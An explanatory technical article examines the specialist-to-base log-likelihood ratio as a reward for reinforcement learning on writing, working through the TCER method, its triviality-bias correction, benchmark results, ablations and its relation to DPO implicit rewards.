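# The log-likelihood ratio between a specialist fine-tune and its base model as a reward signal

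## What does the specialist-to-base likelihood ratio measure?

The specialist-to-base likelihood ratio compares a language model fine-tuned on texts from some domain, such as fiction or mathematics (the specialist), with the same model before fine-tuning (the base). For each word of a text, the ratio is the factor by which fine-tuning raised or lowered that word's probability, usually expressed as a logarithm. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this logarithm as part of a reward for training models to write. Such a reward requires only the two models' probabilities, with no human rater or judge model.

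The base model here is whatever model the domain fine-tuning started from, which can already be a chat model. In the main writing experiment of Wang, Hou and colleagues, it was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Much of the literature instead uses "base model" for a model that has been pretrained on web text but not yet trained to follow instructions.

### Probabilities, fine-tuning and reward

A language model takes a text, called the context, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the examples below treat each word as one token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given everything before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each give a number with thirty zeros after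 the decimal point. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and any less likely token has a negative log-probability. Using natural logarithms, here and below, a probability of 0.5 gives about −0.69 and a probability of 0.002 gives about −6.21.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's parameters to raise the log-probability of the tokens in a set of example texts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that SFT can be written as a policy-gradient method whose coefficient is always one. Every token in an example therefore carries the same weight, so a word in a striking metaphor counts as much as the comma after it. Quality is judged only when somebody chooses the examples, and the survey describes the curated dataset as an implicit reward from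 human selection. The specialist can pick up any regularity in those examples, including habits of punctuation and layout that nobody meant to teach.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates a text, a reward function scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring texts more probable. For open-ended tasks, the score is a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against a proxy degenerates. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and excessive special characters among the symptoms.

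The common safeguard is a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two distributions is the average of the log ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under the first. In training, the first distribution is the policy and the second is a frozen reference model, most often the model from which the policy started. The objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where β is a number the developer sets. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. The penalty bites hardest where the policy gives substantial probability to text that the reference model treats as nearly impossible.

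Work in this area often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). The algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. In the standard version, every token in an answer receives that answer's normalised score. Earlier methods had to train a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy, alongside it to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group average instead.

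### Why do without a judge?

In mathematics and programming, the reward can be a simple check of whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. Writing has no such check. *StoryAlign* (2026) attributes this to the lack of standard solutions and the subjectivity of the task, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of reward design to missing ground truth.

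One way around this is to train a reward model on human preferences between pairs of texts. This takes a lot of annotation. *StoryAlign*, for example, describes a creative-writing dataset with 43,827 human-labelled pairs. Annotators also often disagree about writing, which makes consistent labels hard to get. *POLARIS* (2026) further argues that trained reward models reduce quality to a single number, need their own training pipeline, and can become outdated as the policy's output drifts away from the texts they were trained on.

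The other way is to prompt a strong general model to act as judge. This costs money for every text the policy generates, and a reinforcement learning run generates many. The bigger problem may be that a policy trained on the judge's scores would learn to write worse. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges and generated scoring rubrics systematically underrate expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose.

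The likelihood ratio is appealing because it requires only a corpus of good domain text and two models that the developer already has after fine-tuning. Like other reward models, however, it reduces each text to a single number, and it can become stale because its two models normally stay frozen while the policy changes. It also takes a modest amount of extra compute, since both models must process every text that the policy generates. Wang, Hou and colleagues set aside two GPUs for this, in addition to a cluster of sixteen.

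### The definition

Write π_b for the base model's probabilities and π_s for the specialist's. The log-likelihood ratio of a token is

φ(token | context) = log π_s(token | context) − log π_b(token | context)

with the same context in both terms. Wang, Hou and colleagues arrive at it by splitting the specialist's log-probability into two parts, log π_s = log π_b + φ. The first part is the log-probability that the token had before any domain training, and the second is the change that the domain training made. They call φ the "specific information gain". Direct preference optimisation, a method of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also rests on a log ratio between a trained model and its starting point.

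Over a text the token ratios add up. Take a prompt x and a text y made of tokens y₁ to y_T. The sum of the log π_s terms is the logarithm of the product of the specialist's token probabilities, which is log π_s(y | x), and the same holds for the base model. Subtracting one from the other gives

φ(y₁) + φ(y₂) + … + φ(y_T) = log π_s(y | x) − log π_b(y | x)

where each φ is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. No approximation enters, so the token-by-token values are an exact breakdown of a single fact about the whole text, namely how many times more probable it is under the specialist than under the base model. One practical choice remains. The sum can grow in size with the length of the text, and GRPO in its usual form wants one score per text, so somebody has to decide between the sum and the average. Wang, Hou and colleagues average their token rewards. An average of φ is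 the whole-text log ratio divided by the number of tokens, which is a different quantity and can rank two texts of unequal length differently.

A positive φ means that fine-tuning made the token more probable in that context, and a negative φ means that it made the token less probable. A value of 0.69 corresponds to a doubling of the probability and −0.69 to a halving. Zero means that the probability did not change, not that the token is of middling quality. Both models may give probability 0.99 to the only grammatical continuation and 0.0001 to a blunder, and φ would be zero for both tokens.

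Because probabilities over the vocabulary sum to one, if some tokens in a context have positive φ, others must have negative φ. And because π_s can never exceed 1, φ can never exceed −log π_b. This upper bound is low for tokens that are already likely under the base model, even if the specialist gives them a probability close to one, and it rises as the base probability falls.

### A four-word example

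Suppose the specialist was fine-tuned on literary fiction, the context ends with a line of dialogue, and only four words can follow. The probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Base model | Specialist | Specialist ÷ base | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| replied | 0.1999 | 0.198 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| murmured | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.10 |
| susurrated | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 20 | 3.00 |

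Of the four words, "said" has the lowest φ, although it is the specialist's most probable word. The highest φ belongs to "susurrated", which the specialist produces only twice in a thousand lines of dialogue. This is because the ratio measures proportional change, and fine-tuning made "susurrated" twenty times as common. Over ten thousand lines, that adds 19 appearances, while "murmured" gains 2,000. The main changes to the model's dialogue are therefore the increase in "murmured" and the decline of "said".

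The maximum values of φ differ just as sharply. Even if the specialist wrote "said" after every line of dialogue, its φ would be only 0.36. The φ of "susurrated" could in principle reach 9.21.

We can check the whole-text rule with the same numbers. If a passage has two such lines of dialogue, the first followed by "said" and the second by "murmured", and the two models give every other word the same probability, the log ratios sum to −0.34 + 1.10 = 0.76. The passage is therefore about 2.14 times as probable under the specialist as under the base model. Multiplying the probability ratios, 0.71 and 3, gives the same result apart from rounding.

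The average φ is much less extreme than the maximum. If the specialist chooses the word, the average is about 0.17, which is the KL divergence of the specialist from the base model. If the base model chooses, the average is about −0.13, which is minus the KL divergence in the other direction. For any two models that differ, φ is positive on average for text sampled from the specialist and negative on average for text sampled from the base model. In the specialist's average, "murmured" contributes 0.33, while "susurrated", which has the highest φ, contributes only 0.006 because the specialist so rarely writes it. That extreme value hardly matters when the specialist generates the text, but it can matter a great deal when another model selects words for their high φ.

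In statistics, a likelihood ratio weighs the evidence for one source of some data against another. Suppose a line of dialogue is equally likely, before we see the next word, to have come from the specialist or the base model. If the next word is "murmured", the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the specialist. If it is "susurrated", they become 20 to 1, and if it is "said", they become 7 to 5 in favour of the base model. φ is the logarithm of that shift in the odds. Strictly, then, φ measures how strongly a word indicates that the specialist, rather than the base model, wrote the text. The calculation doesn't include quality, so a high φ goes with good writing only to the extent that good writing is what distinguishes the fine-tuning examples from the base model's ordinary output.

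Wang, Hou and colleagues make a somewhat stronger claim, that the ratio "favors tokens that are characteristic of the specialist's domain". This seems right for "murmured", but for "susurrated" it depends on what "characteristic" means, since a word can be strong evidence that a text is literary fiction while being very rare in literary fiction. One such word would barely change the average over a long text, but its effect is still present in the per-token signal.

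GRPO also normalises the scores within each group before it updates the policy. For example, suppose each answer is a single word, φ is the entire reward, and the policy has generated "said", "said", "replied" and "murmured". The group's average is 0.10 and its standard deviation is 0.59, so after normalisation "murmured" scores 1.69, each "said" scores −0.75 and "replied" scores −0.19. The update therefore makes "replied" less probable because it scored below the group's average, even though fine-tuning barely changed its probability. The zero point of φ has no effect, since adding any constant to all four rewards would leave the update the same.

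If "susurrated" replaces "replied", it scores 1.57, and the score for "murmured" falls from 1.69 to 0.18. A policy that starts from the specialist would generate "susurrated" about once in five hundred attempts, so most small groups would not contain it. In a group that does, "murmured" loses nearly all of the reinforcement it would otherwise have received.

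## How has the ratio been built into a reward for training?

Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward (TCER), which Wang, Hou and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, combines φ with a second signal, the specialist's log-probability for each token. Researchers had already trained models for mathematics on log-probabilities of this kind. When Wang, Hou and colleagues tried this on writing, scores mostly improved but the text became more predictable, so they added φ to correct that.

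### Triviality bias

An endogenous reward is a model's own log-probability for a token, with nothing subtracted. In TCER the model is the frozen specialist, so the endogenous reward is log π_s. Some theory supports the hope that a model fine-tuned on good writing will give good writing a high probability.

The trouble is that the specialist gives its highest probabilities to the most predictable words. To see where this leads, fix a context and let the policy choose any probabilities π(v) for the possible next tokens v. Its average reward is

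Σ π(v) log π_s(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is a weighted average of fixed numbers. It cannot exceed the largest of them, and it reaches the largest only if all the weight sits on the token that has it. The policy that maximises the reward therefore gives probability 1 to the specialist's top token and 0 to everything else (if several tokens tie for the top, any mixture of them does equally well).

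In the fiction example, the endogenous reward is −0.69 for "said", −1.20 for "murmured", −1.62 for "replied" and −6.21 for "susurrated". A policy that copies the specialist earns −1.04 on average, so it could raise its reward to −0.69 by giving up all variety and writing "said" after every line of dialogue.

Rearranging the sum shows what the policy trades away:

average of log π_s = −KL(policy ‖ specialist) − entropy of the policy

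Entropy is the average of −log π under the policy's own choices. It is zero for a policy that always writes the same word, and it grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The reward therefore directly penalizes variety. A copy of the specialist gets a penalty of 0 from the KL term and 1.04 from entropy, while a policy that always writes "said" gets 0.69 from the KL term and 0 from entropy.

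The usual KL penalty could in principle prevent the collapse, but only if it is large enough. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the best policy under a penalty of weight β gives each output a probability proportional to exp(reward/β) times its probability under the penalty's reference model. TCER's experiments use β = 0.001. "Said" earns 0.51 more reward than "murmured", so the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of "said" over "murmured" by e to the power 511. GRPO's normalisation changes the exact figure, but a penalty this weak cannot preserve the specialist's variety in the long run, and stopping training early probably does more to preserve it.

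Wang, Hou and colleagues call the resulting drift "triviality bias". In writing, high-probability tokens mostly belong to stock phrases, so a policy's text becomes more formulaic as it shifts toward them.

He, Zuo and colleagues found independent evidence for the mechanism when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics problems with five different rewards, all derived from the model's own outputs. In nearly every setting they tried, accuracy rose at first and later fell, and tuning affected only when it fell. Rewarding the average log-probability per token eventually led the model to repeat itself, because repeating a phrase makes the next token easy to predict, which raises the average. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to overly short answers, because each extra token can only lower the product.

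Their setup differs from TCER's because the policy itself was the scorer and could grow more confident as it trained. A frozen specialist removes that feedback loop but leaves the incentive to repeat, since a frozen language model also assigns high probability to a phrase that has already appeared several times.

The drift does less harm in mathematics, where a model's most confident answer is often the right one. He and colleagues also trained on 25 problems one at a time, and the correctness of the model's top answer changed in only three. Training mostly made the model more confident in the answer it already ranked highest. The same approach would suit writing if a specialist's most predictable text were also its best, which seems unlikely.

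Another response to the problem is to reward the log-probability of a text that the policy cannot alter. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) let the policy write out its reasoning, then rewarded it with the log-probability of a reference answer from the dataset. Because that answer is fixed, the policy cannot raise its reward by writing a blander one. On long-form answers, though, this method only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the policy's reasoning became very short.

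### The TCER formula

Wang, Hou and colleagues keep the endogenous reward and add φ to it:

r = log π_s + k (1 − π_s)^λ φ

The constant k sets the size of the correction. The factor (1 − π_s)^λ, which the paper calls a gate, shrinks the correction for tokens to which the specialist assigns high probability. The paper uses k = 3 and λ = 2. With λ = 2, the gate is 0.0001 for a token with specialist probability 0.99, 0.25 at probability 0.5, and 0.81 at probability 0.1.

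They also smooth φ by adding ε = 0.00001 to both probabilities before taking the ratio. Without this, a token that the base model considers almost impossible could produce an enormous reward. Smoothing keeps both probabilities between ε and 1 + ε, so the size of φ cannot exceed log((1 + ε)/ε), which is about 11.5, and the correction cannot exceed about 34.5 in either direction.

| Next word | log π_s | Gate | Smoothed φ | TCER reward |
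|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.34 | −0.95 |
| replied | −1.62 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −1.64 |
| murmured | −1.20 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| susurrated | −6.21 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 2.47 |

"Said" has lost its lead to "murmured", as intended. "Susurrated", however, has gone from last place to first.

The gate works well on tokens that are nearly certain from context, such as the second half of a name or a closing quotation mark. These make up much of any text, and the gate shrinks their correction almost to zero. It does the same for boilerplate that the specialist has learned thoroughly. For example, if fine-tuning raised the probability of a heading from 0.0001 to 0.95, its smoothed φ would be about 9.1, but the gate would cut the whole correction to 0.07. The drawback is that the gate also shrinks the correction for real domain content that the specialist has learned well.

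When π_s is small, the gate is close to 1 (0.996 for "susurrated"), so it barely affects rare words. The endogenous term mostly restrains them instead. With k = 3, their reward is roughly log π_b + 4φ. A word that starts at 1 in 10,000 scores about −6.6 if fine-tuning doubles its probability, which is far below "said", and it needs roughly an elevenfold increase before its reward turns positive. Most rare words therefore score badly, but the few that fine-tuning boosted strongly score higher than any other words.

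Smoothing helps a little with the rarest words. If a word's probability rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, its true φ is 4.6, but its smoothed φ is only 0.68.

The argument about the endogenous reward's maximum also applies to TCER. In a given context, r is a fixed number for each token, so the policy that maximises it puts all its probability on one token, which is "susurrated" in the example. The correction changes which token the policy would collapse onto if training ran to the end, but it does not by itself make variety the best choice.

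### From token rewards to an update

Two features of the training procedure keep the policy from overusing "susurrated". The first is that the policy must write a word before it can be rewarded for it. For each prompt, Wang, Hou and colleagues sample eight texts, called rollouts, from the policy, which starts as a copy of the specialist. They sample at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones. In the example, this lowers the probability of "susurrated" from 2 in 1,000 to about 2 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the eight rollouts uses the word at any one line of dialogue is then about 0.2%.

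The second protection is averaging the token rewards over a text. Replacing one "murmured" with "susurrated" in a 500-token text raises the average by about 0.004, and the word shares the credit for that increase with the rest of the text. The protection is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and can magnify small differences when the eight texts score alike. Averaging also has a drawback: φ scores each token, but the policy receives only the average, so neither "murmured" nor "susurrated" gets credit of its own.

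Wang, Hou and colleagues also add a ninth text to each group, the dataset's own answer to the prompt. This changes the average and standard deviation against which GRPO measures the eight rollouts, but it cannot change their ranking. They intend it to raise the average, so that bland rollouts fall below it and become less probable.

The idea resembles an earlier method for mathematics. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) added a solution from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to each group of seven rollouts. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They had discarded DeepSeek-R1's incorrect solutions, so the added solution always earned 1.

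TCER has no such guarantee. The specialist may well assign a lower probability to an unfamiliar human story than to a text sampled at temperature 0.7, and the φ term may not offset this. In that case the added answer lowers the average, and bland rollouts compare better against it. Adding an answer also requires the reinforcement learning stage to have example answers as well as prompts.

The remaining settings are conventional. Both scoring models stay frozen so the reward does not shift during training. For writing tasks, Wang, Hou and colleagues fine-tune the specialist for one pass over half of a dataset and take the prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half. They then run 1,000 updates, with rollouts of up to 8,000 tokens.

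### Does TCER reward diverse text?

Wang, Hou and colleagues offer a proof that it does. They compare a text whose tokens are all nearly certain under the specialist with a "diverse" text, in which the specialist's probabilities vary from token to token with standard deviation σ. Their conclusion is

reward of diverse text − reward of near-certain text ≥ k σ^(λ+1) × average of |φ| > 0

The proof has two faults. It takes the absolute value of φ, so every change in probability counts as a gain, whereas the actual reward keeps the sign of φ and is lower for tokens that fine-tuning made less probable. The proof also drops the endogenous term at the final step, although log π_s is by definition lower for less certain tokens.

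For example, suppose half the tokens in a text are certain under both models and the other half resemble "said", with probability 0.5 under the specialist and 0.7 under the base model. Here σ is 0.25 and the average of |φ| is 0.17. According to the inequality, this text should have a higher reward than one made entirely of certain tokens, by at least 0.008. Its actual reward is −0.47, while the text of certain tokens gets 0.

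Strongly negative values of φ occur in practice. In one English sample that Wang, Hou and colleagues print, a blank line scores −9.1 under the endogenous reward and −29.5 under TCER. From these scores, φ works out to about −6.8, so fine-tuning cut the probability of a blank line at that point roughly a thousandfold.

A token that both models consider certain earns 0, so an uncertain token earns more only if the correction exceeds the loss from log π_s. For specialist probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, fine-tuning must have made the token at least 2.3 to 2.6 times as probable. "Murmured" meets this condition because its probability tripled, but a word whose probability only doubled would not. The reward therefore favours predictable words except where fine-tuning made a less predictable word much more likely.

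The evidence from training fits this more modest reading. Wang, Hou and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy at each token during reinforcement learning. Entropy tended to fall under the endogenous reward, in both writing and mathematics, but it fell more slowly and stayed higher under TCER. So the correction seems to slow the loss of variety without stopping it. Entropy is only a rough guide to variety, though, since a policy that splits its probability between synonyms can have high entropy while producing the same story every time.

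### Results on writing

Most of the writing experiments use DeepWriting, a dataset of 20,000 examples. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) assembled it from online writing forums, out-of-copyright books and existing instruction datasets for *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*. Each example includes a plan for the text, written by a model whose prompts encouraged musing phrases such as "Hmm...maybe I can...". If the specialist was trained to produce these plans, φ would reward that manner of planning along with the prose. The plans probably were part of its training targets, since a model judge criticized one essay from a policy trained on the endogenous reward for containing a lengthy planning section.

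The evaluation covers nine scores from three benchmarks. LongBench-Write contributes one score for very long texts. HelloBench contributes two, one for open-ended questions and one for continuing a text. WritingBench contributes six, one for each field of writing. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores change as it is trained on DeepWriting.

| Benchmark | Base model | Specialist | + endogenous reward | + TCER |
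|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Write | 74.7 | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| HelloBench, open questions | 72.0 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| HelloBench, continuation | 76.3 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| WritingBench, academic and engineering | 58.9 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| WritingBench, finance and business | 56.8 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 73.1 |
| WritingBench, politics and law | 56.5 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| WritingBench, literature and arts | 54.0 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
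| WritingBench, education | 59.9 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| WritingBench, advertising and marketing | 60.0 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 71.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain, adding 9.1 points on average. TCER adds another 3.6, and the endogenous reward alone would have added 1.9 of those. φ contributes the remaining 1.6 or so, ranging from 0.1 points in academic writing to 3.2 in literature and arts.

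That pattern is encouraging because triviality bias should be most harmful in literature. Wang, Hou and colleagues also applied both rewards to DeepWriter-8B, which Wang, Que and colleagues had already fine-tuned on DeepWriting. The endogenous reward lowered its literature score from 70.6 to 69.6, while TCER raised it to 74.2. The pattern is much weaker on a third model, LongWriter-8B, where TCER beat the endogenous reward in literature by only 0.4 points and most of the improvement on WritingBench came from the endogenous reward.

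TCER scores higher than the endogenous reward in 25 of 27 comparisons across the three models. The two exceptions are both on DeepWriter-8B, where the endogenous reward does better on HelloBench continuation (86.9 against 86.2) and in educational writing (77.3 against 76.7). The differences are often under a point, but such a consistent lead would be surprising if φ added nothing.

TCER needs no judge during training, but the evidence that it works comes from model judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged LongBench-Write and WritingBench, and GPT-4o judged HelloBench. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist*, a form published with the paper, Wang, Hou and colleagues confirm that they used no human annotators. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that model judges underrate expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose. A method could therefore gain points by producing more of the prose that such judges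 like, so it is unclear how well the scores measure writing quality.

The size of the random error is also unclear. The paper describes the scores as averages over three independent runs, while the checklist describes them as averages of three evaluations by model judges. If the checklist is right, the averaging reduces noise in the judging but not the variation between training runs.

These scores vary between papers, even for the same model. Wang, Que and colleagues originally reported 91.3 for DeepWriter-8B on LongBench-Write, and 82.6 and 87.5 on the two parts of HelloBench. Wang, Hou and colleagues later listed the same model at 85.6, 77.8 and 85.7 before further training, and at 87.3, 82.2 and 86.2 after TCER. On all three measures, the two papers' scores for DeepWriter-8B before TCER differ by more than TCER's gain, and the model scores lower after TCER than in the original report.

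On WritingBench, all six starting scores for LongWriter-8B agree with those of Wang, Que and colleagues to within 0.1 points, which would be unusually close for two separate rounds of model judging. Wang, Hou and colleagues may have reused the earlier paper's scores. If so, part of the measured improvement could come from differences between the two evaluations. This would not affect the comparison between TCER and the endogenous reward, which is the one that bears on φ.

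### Results on mathematics

Mathematics benchmarks have known answers, so they can be scored without a judge. Wang, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 worked solutions, following the data recipe of Yan, Li and colleagues. They then ran 500 reinforcement learning updates on a separate set of problems, using a reward that did not check whether the answers were correct.

The average over six benchmarks was 44.1 for the specialist, 48.9 after training on the endogenous reward, and 50.2 after TCER. With Llama3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, the averages were 30.9, 31.9 and 33.6. TCER scored highest on every benchmark except MATH-500 with the Qwen model, where it scored 86.4 and the model trained on the endogenous reward scored 87.0.

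For Qwen, the endogenous reward accounts for 4.8 of the 6.1 points gained, as one would expect if making the model more confident in its most likely answers helps when those answers tend to be right. For Llama, whose specialist solves far fewer problems, the endogenous reward added only 1 point and φ added 1.7.

For comparison, Yan and colleagues report the same six scores for their own fine-tuned model, which reinforcement learning on answer correctness raised from 44.1 to 48.2. Their full method, which trains on the model's own attempts together with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, reached 50.1. TCER appears to have done as well without checking any answers.

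The comparison is rough, however, because the two teams used different problems for reinforcement learning. TCER's two-point lead over training on correct answers is also uneven. It leads by 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME (a competition with few problems), 4.8 on Minerva and 3.0 on the 2025 AIME, but is slightly behind on the other three benchmarks. The safest conclusion is that TCER can substantially improve a mathematical specialist whose training solutions came from a much stronger model.

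### Which parts of TCER matter?

Wang, Hou and colleagues repeated the main writing experiment with parts of the method removed. The last column below is a plain average of all nine benchmark scores.

| Version | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, continuation | WritingBench, literature | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, before reinforcement learning | 83.1 | 85.8 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| Gated φ only | 76.2 | 72.0 | 60.1 | 68.3 |
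| Endogenous reward + φ without the gate | 81.5 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 72.3 |
| Endogenous reward only | 84.5 | 84.7 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| TCER without the dataset's answer | 85.7 | 85.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Full TCER | 86.3 | 86.4 | 67.8 | 75.9 |

Training on the gated φ alone made the specialist worse on all nine benchmarks. Wang, Hou and colleagues conclude that the endogenous term is needed for quality and coherence. This may be because the gated φ alone can score a blunder above a good word. When both models assign a probability of 0.0001 to a blunder, its φ is zero, so its reward is also zero, while the good word "said" gets −0.25. With the endogenous term restored, the blunder scores −9.2.

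Removing only the gate is less harmful. The average returns to the specialist's level, with five benchmarks above it and four below, including LongBench-Write at 81.5. Rare words are probably not the cause, because the gate barely affects them. It mostly reduces the rewards of moderately likely words, so it widens the lead of "susurrated" over "murmured" from 0.4 to 2.1.

Learned boilerplate is a more plausible cause. For the heading whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.95, the reward would be about 27 without the gate and roughly zero with it. A few such tokens could dominate the average for a whole text.

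Leaving out the dataset's answer lowers the average by only 0.7 points. The largest drop, 2.9 points, is on HelloBench's open questions, and two of the WritingBench scores rise slightly.

With k and λ both set to 1, TCER averages 73.6, which is lower than the 74.2 of the endogenous reward with no correction. A small amount of φ therefore appears to lower scores, while a larger amount raises them. There may be a real threshold, but random variation of about half a point would explain the result equally well. Raising k to 4 with λ at 2 gives slightly lower scores on every benchmark than the chosen setting of k = 3 and λ = 2. Wang, Hou and colleagues chose that setting by comparing scores on the same benchmarks that they report as results, so the published scores for TCER are probably slightly too high.

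None of these experiments trains a model on φ alone. The ablated versions remove either the endogenous term or the gate, but not both. Training on φ alone would have been simple, and it would not have required choosing k, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

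## How does the ratio relate to implicit rewards learned from preferences or correct answers?

Researchers were using log ratios of this kind as rewards well before TCER. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The log ratio between the trained model and its starting point then serves as an implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute without training a separate reward model. The algebra behind DPO also applies to a specialist and its base model. However, there is some reason to think DPO's ratio measures quality, because DPO trains on both better and worse answers. The specialist's ratio lacks this justification because its training data contain no such comparison.

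### From a reward to a ratio and back

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the usual KL-penalised objective, the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here r(x, y) is the reward for a text y that the policy π writes in response to a prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model. In DPO the reference model is normally an SFT model, and the policy starts as a copy of it.

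The best policy, written π_opt here, has the exponential form that He and colleagues restated:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible text y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

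We can use this to check that π_opt really is the best policy. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π_opt.

Normally a developer knows the reward and uses the formula to find the best policy. DPO uses the formula in reverse. It treats the model in training as the best policy for some unknown reward and adjusts the model until that reward matches people's choices. The obstacle is Z(x), which nobody can compute because it sums over every possible text.

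Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the obstacle. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels in the difference. The loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is then

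−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the implicit reward currently ranks the pair. At the start, both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. If the preferred answer's implicit reward is already higher by 3, the weight is about 0.05. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

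They also prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a model π whose implicit reward differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. This difference changes neither the preferences between answers nor the best policy, so writing the reward this way excludes nothing important.

### What the ratio means for a single token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a version of this result for individual tokens. Let s be the prompt together with everything written so far, and let V(s) be the value of that position, meaning the most reward that a policy can expect from there on, after subtracting the KL penalty. Writing a token a earns the token's own reward, r(s, a), and leads to a longer text s′ with value V(s′). The best policy satisfies

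β log [π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the earlier formula applied to one token. The total r(s, a) + V(s′) replaces the reward, and V(s) replaces β log Z(x). The right-hand side is known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. It is the token's own reward plus the change in value from s to s′.

As an example, suppose the reference model solves an equation either by factoring or by guessing, each half the time. Factoring leads to the right answer in 80% of cases and guessing in 20%. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. The value is 0.62 at the start, 0.86 after factoring and 0.30 after guessing, which gives these log ratios:

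| First step | Answer | Log ratio of first step | Log ratio of answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | right | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| factor | wrong | 0.24 | −0.86 | −0.62 |
| guess | right | −0.32 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| guess | wrong | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

The total depends only on whether the answer is right, and it is exactly 1 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, as the reward is. The values for individual steps are more informative. Factoring earns no reward of its own, but its log ratio is positive because it makes a right answer more likely.

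Other rewards would produce the same ratios. Suppose the reward included a bonus of 0.5 for factoring, which the model lost when it gave an answer. Every complete solution would still earn 1 or 0, so the best policy and its log ratios would be the same.

This is an example of reward shaping. In general, shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each partial text and adds the change in potential to each token's reward:

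r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole text, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential of the prompt. If the potential is zero at the end of every text, shaping changes the total reward of every answer to a given prompt by the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping does not change the best policy, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that it also does not change the preferences between whole answers. The advantage formula is a shaped reward with V as the potential.

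The two models therefore determine each token's log ratio, but not the token rewards behind it. In the fiction example, "murmured" has a φ of 1.10. Under the advantage reading, the word might be good in itself or might tend to lead to good text later, and the two models' probabilities are the same in either case.

### Do the scores fall on the words that matter?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues examined token-level implicit rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about whether to negotiate a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the two errors stood out, while the scores of the other tokens stayed about the same. This is encouraging because the model's training compared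 only whole summaries. But they show just this example and a few more in an appendix, and they present it as qualitative evidence.

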